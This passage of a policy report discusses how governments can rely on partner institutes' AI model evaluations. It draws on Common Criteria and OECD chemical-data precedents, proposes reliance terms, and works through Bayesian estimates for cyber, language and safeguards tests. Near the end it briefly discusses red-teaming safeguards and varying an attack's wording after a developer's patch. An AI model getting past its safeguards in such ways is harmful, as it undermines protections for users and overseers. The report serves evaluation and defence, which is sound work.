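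American law can also limit what a partner can send. Export controls cover technical information as well as goods and software. Reddie describes their application to AI models as unsettled, since people anywhere can use a model that stays on American servers. The Commerce Department might conceivably treat a detailed account of how testers drew hacking skills out of a model as controlled information. The June ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so a British specialist on a staff exchange there could have lost access to the model overnight.

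### Tests to keep at home

Britain had the best-funded testing institute in the world and still could not test Mythos 5.1 in September, so a national testing team does not guarantee access to models. A government should therefore decide separately which tests it must be able to run and how it will get access to models. Most of the tests that a partner cannot run for it can be run on released models.

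| Capability | Why a partner cannot fully replace it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models in the national language and against national law | A partner's staff write and judge requests for their own public | Products on sale |
| Testing models and agents against copies of the government's own systems | The results expose faults that a government would not want to share | Products on sale, plus a realistic copy of the network |
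| Testing how essential services cope if a foreign model disappears | Only the operators know what depends on the model | None to the developer's systems |
| Checking a partner's result by reading transcripts and rerunning a sample | A partner cannot independently check itself | Transcripts, and ideally a model both sides can use |
| Testing a new model within days of release | A partner may be slow, silent or cut off | Products on sale, with tasks ready in advance |
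| Testing the most dangerous abilities before release | A partner can replace it for as long as it shares | The developer's consent, or a legal power |

Few governments seem to test how services would cope without a foreign model, and events in June gave them a reason to start. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a white paper which argues that Washington has now shown it can withdraw American models from service, and that this should change how Britain uses them in critical infrastructure. A test would be simple in principle, since a government could switch the model off in a trial environment and see what stops working.

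A government with a handful of specialists should first learn to check its partner's results, since that skill makes every foreign report more useful. It can then add testing in the national language, because officials and outside linguists can do much of it. Domestic companies could do some of the infrastructure work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help set the requirements for this kind of "sovereign assurance" and that Britain's accreditation service certify firms that meet them. Smaller countries may have no such firms, and any company that also sells services to AI developers would need the same conflict-of-interest checks as a foreign institute.

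Pre-release testing for biological or cyber dangers is the hardest case. A government that would have to act within days if a test found such a danger, for example because it runs networks that hostile states regularly attack, has good reason to keep a small team of its own, even if the team usually works from a partner's results. The team can practise on released models, including those anyone can download, so that it is ready if the government regains access to unreleased models or the partner stops sharing results. A government with no realistic prospect of access to unreleased models gains little from building a full testing capability and would do better to spend the money on its defences.

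Working with several partners spreads the risk less than it seems to. In April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The arrangement pools skill and money, but all of these governments depend on the same few American developers, so a request like the one in September could cut off several of them at once. The EU is the main exception because of its legal powers, which would be more useful if the AI Office could draw on testers as experienced as Britain's.

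## Drawing up a reliance arrangement, with a worked decision

A government that wants to rely regularly on a partner's tests needs agreed terms, and no government is known to have drawn any up for AI models. Two older schemes come closest. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept each other's security certificates for IT products. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data, they accept each other's safety tests on chemicals. The chemicals scheme is the better guide for AI because its members accept the test data but each government still judges the risk for itself.

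### How governments recognise each other's IT security certificates

The Common Criteria are shared standards for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, databases and smart cards. Under the arrangement, a licensed laboratory evaluates a product once, a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members accept that certificate. Without the arrangement, a company selling a firewall to several governments could face a separate evaluation in each country.

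The original CCRA text dates from May 2000, and its participants included agencies from Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France, Germany and Italy (Common Criteria 2000, opening page). Members ratified a replacement on 8 September 2014, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

The arrangement had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* page, but only about half issue certificates. It had 18 issuing schemes in March 2023, and the five countries that have joined since then accept other members' certificates but do not issue their own.

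Before members let a country issue certificates, their experts follow some of its evaluations as they happen, which they call shadow certification. After that, they reassess the scheme periodically. Poland joined as an accepting country in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023. It probably spent some of those four years preparing its application, but a new AI institute should not expect partners to trust its tests within months.

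Recognition is limited to fairly basic evaluations. The seven assurance levels run from EAL1, which rests on simple functional tests, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. The 2000 arrangement covered levels up to EAL4. The 2014 text generally stops at EAL2, and members may treat a higher certificate as EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024). In September 2023, for example, the Dutch scheme gave an EAL7 certificate to the Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Other members need only treat that certificate as EAL2.

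The limit probably exists because expert judgement is hard to compare across countries. At the higher levels, evaluators study a product's design and source code and try more difficult attacks, so the result depends more on who does the work. Members do recognise evaluations with elements of levels up to EAL4 if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a set of security requirements and tests that members have written together for one type of product.

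The text also lets a government decline to recognise a certificate when the product would protect classified information. This exception would matter far more for AI, because governments mostly want to test models for hacking ability and for help with weapons. An AI arrangement that copied it would cover the tests on which governments least need a partner's help.

Some countries have gone further with fewer partners. A European agreement known as SOG-IS recognised higher levels for smart cards and similar devices. BSI reports that only the German, French, British and Dutch bodies could issue certificates in that domain when the agreement took effect. France and Germany also recognise each other's fixed-time evaluations. The *BSZ CSPN Mutual Recognition Agreement*, published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, commits both sides to maintaining trust in each other's technical judgement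 through open discussion. These evaluations resemble the testing of an unreleased AI model, because a clean result means only that a competent team found nothing in the time it had. An AI evaluation report should therefore state how many expert hours went into the testing.

### What happens when a country stops testing

Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 but still accepts them. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that running a national scheme was no longer a good use of its resources, because it considered evaluating individual products less and less relevant to cybersecurity as a whole and saw limited demand from developers and the British market. New Zealand, one of the original participants, gave up its issuing role in 2021 to reflect how much effort it was putting in. Common Criteria published both explanations.

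These cases support the worry that governments stop testing once they can use someone else's results. But the NCSC promised to keep helping to write protection profiles and international standards, so Britain kept some influence over the tests it no longer ran. A small AI institute could keep similar influence by writing tasks for a partner's test. The British and New Zealand decisions also show that an arrangement needs a rule for what happens if a partner stops testing, since the countries relying on it would need time to find another source.

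Recognition also lets companies choose their tester. The Common Criteria certificate list shows that Microsoft had SQL Server 2017 certified in Germany and the 2019 and 2022 versions certified in Spain. Nothing suggests that it was looking for an easier evaluation. But if every government accepted any institute's result on an AI model, a developer would have a reason to pick the institute with the weakest tests. Thurnherr hopes that shared standards will discourage developers from moving to lenient countries, but under full recognition a developer could use a lenient country's institute without moving there.

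### How governments accept each other's chemical tests

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its decision on Mutual Acceptance of Data on 12 May 1981. Members must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The OECD explains that its decisions bind every member that does not abstain when the Council adopts them.

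The Test Guidelines set out how to run a particular test, such as one for skin irritation, while Good Laboratory Practice governs how a laboratory plans, records, checks and stores any study. The laboratory must write a plan before it starts, have the study audited by people who are not running it, and keep the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.

Members added a system of inspections in 1989. Each country must inspect its laboratories and audit their studies, and the duty to accept data extends only to countries with an authority that does this, according to the Government of Canada. Inspectors from other countries evaluate each national programme every ten years. A country with good reason to doubt a laboratory can ask the laboratory's home authority about it, and a company can tell the OECD if a government wrongly rejects a study.

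Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join by adopting the same rules. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand are full participants, bringing the total to 45 countries, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*.

A government can accept a study without accepting another government's conclusion about it. The 1981 decision requires countries to accept studies "for assessment purposes", and each country keeps the right to set its own level of protection. One government can therefore ban a chemical while another allows it, even though both accepted the same study.

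The scheme removes the need to repeat the tests, but governments still have to review the results. The OECD estimates that testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about €21.5 million and that reviewing the results takes a government about two person-years.

### What the €309 million estimate is worth

The scheme is the main source of the net savings of more than €309 million a year that OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) attributes to its chemical safety work. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of the gross savings, and the calculation for them is short:

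- Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, and testing each costs €21.5 million, so testing them all once costs €236.5 million.
- They sell each product in 3.5 world regions on average, so there are 2.5 further regions that might ask for new tests.
- Without the scheme, those regions would reject an estimated 35% of the data, so companies would spend another 2.5 × 0.35 × €236.5 million, or about €207 million.

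The 35% rejection rate is the weak point of the estimate, because it comes from surveys of the companies that benefit from the scheme and nobody can observe what governments would do without it. If they rejected only 10%, the pesticide savings would fall to about €59 million. The OECD calls its figure conservative, since it assumes that governments would accept 65% of foreign data even if the test methods differed from their own. Even the lower savings would justify the scheme, because the whole chemicals programme costs only about €8 million a year to run.

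Nearly all of the gross savings come from tests that companies do not have to repeat. The same calculation would give small savings for AI at present, because few unreleased models have more than one or two government testers, so there is little repeated testing to remove. The main benefit of an AI arrangement would be evidence for governments that otherwise have none.

### What carries over to AI models

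| Feature of the older schemes | Does it work for AI models? |
|---|---|
| Accept the data and judge the risk at home | Yes, because institutes measure models and do not approve them |
| Rules on planning, auditing and keeping records | Yes, since they do not depend on any one test method |
| Inspection by other members | Yes, but much more often than every ten years |
| Fixed test methods that everyone follows | Only for automated question sets, where institutes have some agreed practice |
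| Certificates that last five years | No, because models, safeguards and tests all change within months |
| A binding duty to accept | Not yet, because institutes cannot show that their harder tests are equivalent |

The rules on records are the most useful part to copy. They only require institutes to plan the work, keep the full logs and have someone outside the team check them before the report goes out, so institutes can follow the rules without agreeing on the best way to test a model. Such a check might have caught the faulty prompts in UK AISI's July 2026 tests.

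Fixed methods are harder to copy for AI because a chemical is the same substance in every laboratory and every year, while a developer can change a model between a partner's test and the model's release. The OECD has continually updated its guidelines for decades, but the underlying biology changes slowly, whereas an AI test can go out of date within one generation of models.

The Common Criteria handle product changes by tying each certificate to an exact version. Spain certified one build of SQL Server 2022 in September 2023 and issued a separate certificate for another build eight months later. AI institutes could likewise tie each evaluation to an exact model version, although a developer may not publicly announce every change to a model.

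Data ownership also differs. A chemical company holds its own studies and can send them to any government, but an AI institute can share its results only as far as its agreement with the developer allows.

### Seven steps for a reliance arrangement

The time limits and sample sizes below are suggestions. No institute has tried them.

1. **Define which tests the arrangement covers.** List them by subject and type, and decide for each whether the partner's result replaces a national test or only adds to it. Automated tests of hacking ability are a reasonable place to start. Leave out tests in the national language and tests on the government's own systems. Each government should keep its own threshold for action. Thurnherr regards thresholds as a political choice that each country may want to make for itself, while the likelihood of a danger is a question of evidence.

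2. **Fix the minimum documentation.** Require the exact model version and safeguard settings, the test protocol, the result of every attempt at every task, the transcripts, the expert hours spent, and a list of tests that the partner ran, withheld or skipped. The partner should get the developer's written consent to pass these on before testing starts, because it will be much harder to get after an alarming result. If some documents are too sensitive to send, the relying government's staff could read them at the partner's offices.

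3. **Check the partner.** Before the first report, both institutes should test the same released model and compare results task by task. The relying government should repeat this exercise every year and send someone to watch at least one evaluation. It should also check again whenever the partner gets a new director, a new mandate or new rules on publication. Ten years between inspections would be far too long for institutes that have themselves existed only since 2023.

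4. **Set a spot-check rate.** The sample should depend on how small a fault the government wants to catch. To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item, it needs about 59 items if 5% are faulty, 29 if 10% are, and 14 if 20% are. Small test sets need slightly fewer. If four tasks in a 40-task suite are faulty, 21 are enough, but that is over half the suite. A government could check every report in the first year and then one in four at random, without warning. At that rate, a fault that recurred in every report would still go unnoticed through eight reports about 10% of the time.

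5. **Keep a right to test.** The partner should agree not to treat the arrangement as a reason for excluding the other government from a model, and to support its request for access if a report leaves an important question open. This clause binds only the partner, so a firm right still needs the developer's agreement or a law.

6. **Set an expiry date for each result.** A clean report on a model's abilities could lapse after six months, and one on its safeguards after one month. Either should lapse sooner if the developer changes the model or the partner finds that its test was too weak. An alarming finding about an ability should not expire on a timer, because a model that could break into a network in May can still do so in November unless someone has changed it.

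7. **Name what ends the arrangement.** The reasons could include a test left off the list in step 2, a failed spot-check that the partner cannot explain, a leak, or an order from the partner's government to withhold results. The partner should also give six months' notice if it plans to stop testing a subject. The text should say whether earlier results remain usable after the end, since a government may have based decisions on them.

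The steps would work for two close allies. Members of a larger group might have very different secrecy rules, so they would probably settle for the minimum of documents and spot-checks that all could accept. The OECD scheme started with a few chemicals, such as mercury, in 1971 and made acceptance of data binding ten years later. An AI arrangement could likewise start with one type of test and add others after the partners have checked each other's work for a year or two.

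### How much a clean report should reassure

The following example is illustrative. A mid-sized institute receives a clean report from its partner, meaning that the partner looked for a dangerous ability in a new model and did not find it. The institute assumes that:

- before any testing, there was a 10% chance that the model had the ability;
- the partner's test finds the ability 80% of the time when it is there;
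- the institute's own test would find it 60% of the time;
- neither test ever reports an ability that is not there.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one. The ability is present in 100 of them and absent from 900. The partner's test finds it in 80 of the 100 and misses it in 20, so 920 models get a clean report, and 20 of those are dangerous. The chance that a model with a clean report has the ability is 20 ÷ 920, or about 2.2%. In general:

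chance after a clean report = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance before the test and d is the test's detection rate.

The institute could now run its own test on the 920 models. If its mistakes are unrelated to the partner's, it finds the ability in 12 of the 20 dangerous models. That would leave 908 models with clean reports from both, of which 8, or about 0.9%, are dangerous. If the institute's test has the same blind spots as the partner's, for instance because both use the same tasks and prompts, it finds none of the 20, and the share of dangerous models stays at about 2.2%.

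A test that shares some of the partner's blind spots falls in between. If it caught 6 of the 20, the chance would be about 1.5%. An institute therefore gains more by making its test different from the partner's than by making it slightly better at finding what the partner already finds.

In this example, the institute should not replace the partner's report with its own weaker test. That test alone would miss 40 of the 100 dangerous models, and a model that passed it would have about a 4.3% chance of being dangerous, almost double the chance after the partner's report.

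The starting assumption matters more than either detection rate:

| Chance before testing | After partner's clean report | After own clean report only | After both, independent | After both, same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 29% | 7% | 17% |
| 90% | 64% | 78% | 42% | 64% |

If a model very probably has an ability, a clean report is more likely to mean that the test missed the ability than that the model lacks it. The institute should therefore use the results of earlier models to estimate how likely the model is to have the ability, and write that estimate down before it reads the report.

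In the basic example, repeating the test reveals a missed danger in 12 of 920 cases, or about one in 77. Repeating it is worth the cost only if the government could act on the finding and so prevent harm worth at least 77 times the cost of the test.

The 80% and 60% are guesses, and no institute has published a detection rate for its tests. Two institutes could estimate theirs by testing several models that a third party knows to have a certain ability. They should also count how often one found the ability when the other missed it, because that is the only direct evidence on shared blind spots.

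### What a spot-check adds

The 80% figure holds only if the partner's test ran properly. If there is a 10% chance that a fault, such as a broken tool, made the whole test useless, the partner finds only 72 of the 100 dangerous models. The chance that a model is dangerous despite a clean report then rises from 2.2% to 3.0%.

If the institute carries out a spot-check that would catch nine out of ten such faults, and the partner's work passes, the chance falls to about 2.3%. A full independent test would lower it to about 1.2%, but would take far longer and need access to the model. A spot-check can often be done from transcripts alone, but it confirms only that the partner did what it intended to do. It cannot find an ability that a properly run test was too weak to reveal.

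The institute can use these figures if it decides beforehand how much remaining risk it will accept. With a limit of 5%, it could accept the partner's report without checking; with 2.5%, it would need a spot-check; and with 2%, it would have to run a different test of its own.

### Choosing for a cyber test

Suppose the partner reports that a new model could not break into a simulated company network. For a small model that is clearly weaker than the current leaders, 10% may be a fair starting estimate, and the best choice is to accept the report if it passes a spot-check. Rerunning the partner's test on the same network would miss whatever the first test missed, so the institute would do better to test the model, once it is on sale, against copies of its own government's systems.

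The answer changes for a model from a family that has already solved such a test. After GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved Zero Energy, a sensible starting estimate of the chance that their successor could break in would be at least 90%. A clean report would lower that chance only from 90% to 64%. The institute should not accept the report, even from the best testers, until the partner has explained it. The transcripts may show that the model was given wrong instructions, ran out of time or refused to take part. If they show nothing unusual, the institute should plan as if the model had the ability.

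The government does not need to run a second test before acting on an alarming report. The transcripts will show whether the model broke in, and checking them takes hours instead of weeks.

### Choosing for a test in the national language

Here the institute should run its own test. A partner that tested in English would probably miss most failures that appear only in another language. If its detection rate for them were 10%, a clean report would lower the chance of a failure only from 10% to 9.1%. If the institute's own test, with a detection rate of 60%, also found nothing, the chance would fall to 3.8%. Without the partner's report, a clean result from that test would lower the chance to 4.3%, so the report adds very little.

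A starting estimate of 10% is probably too low in any case. In the Network's exercise in ten languages, scores for resisting attempts to bypass the model's instructions were only about 50% in some languages. The institute can test the product on sale. It could still borrow the partner's list of subjects and grading rules, as long as its own staff write the requests and check the marks.

### Choosing for a safeguards test

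A clean safeguards report means that the partner's experts failed to get past the protections. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so the starting estimate that a weakness exists should be very high. If it is 95%, a clean report lowers it only to 79%, and a second clean and independent test still leaves it at 60%. The institute would learn more by asking how long the protections held. Finding no weakness in 200 expert hours is much stronger evidence than finding none in six, and two institutes can compare these figures.

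Red teaming is the kind of test most worth repeating, so the institute should run its own short red-teaming exercise on the released product, limited to perhaps 40 expert hours, without starting from the partner's attack methods. It could agree with the partner to exchange methods afterwards, so that both learn which weaknesses only one of them found.

If the partner found a weakness, the institute should accept the finding and check on release day whether the attack still works, since a developer can repair a weakness within a day, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. The institute should also try small variations on the attack, because the developer may have blocked one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

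An institute without red-teamers cannot make this choice and should not treat the partner's clean report on the safeguards as a substitute. It should assume that a determined person can get past the safeguards and base its decision on what the model could do without them. The partner's test of the model's abilities therefore matters more than the safeguards report, and the institute's few specialists should read the transcripts of that test first.
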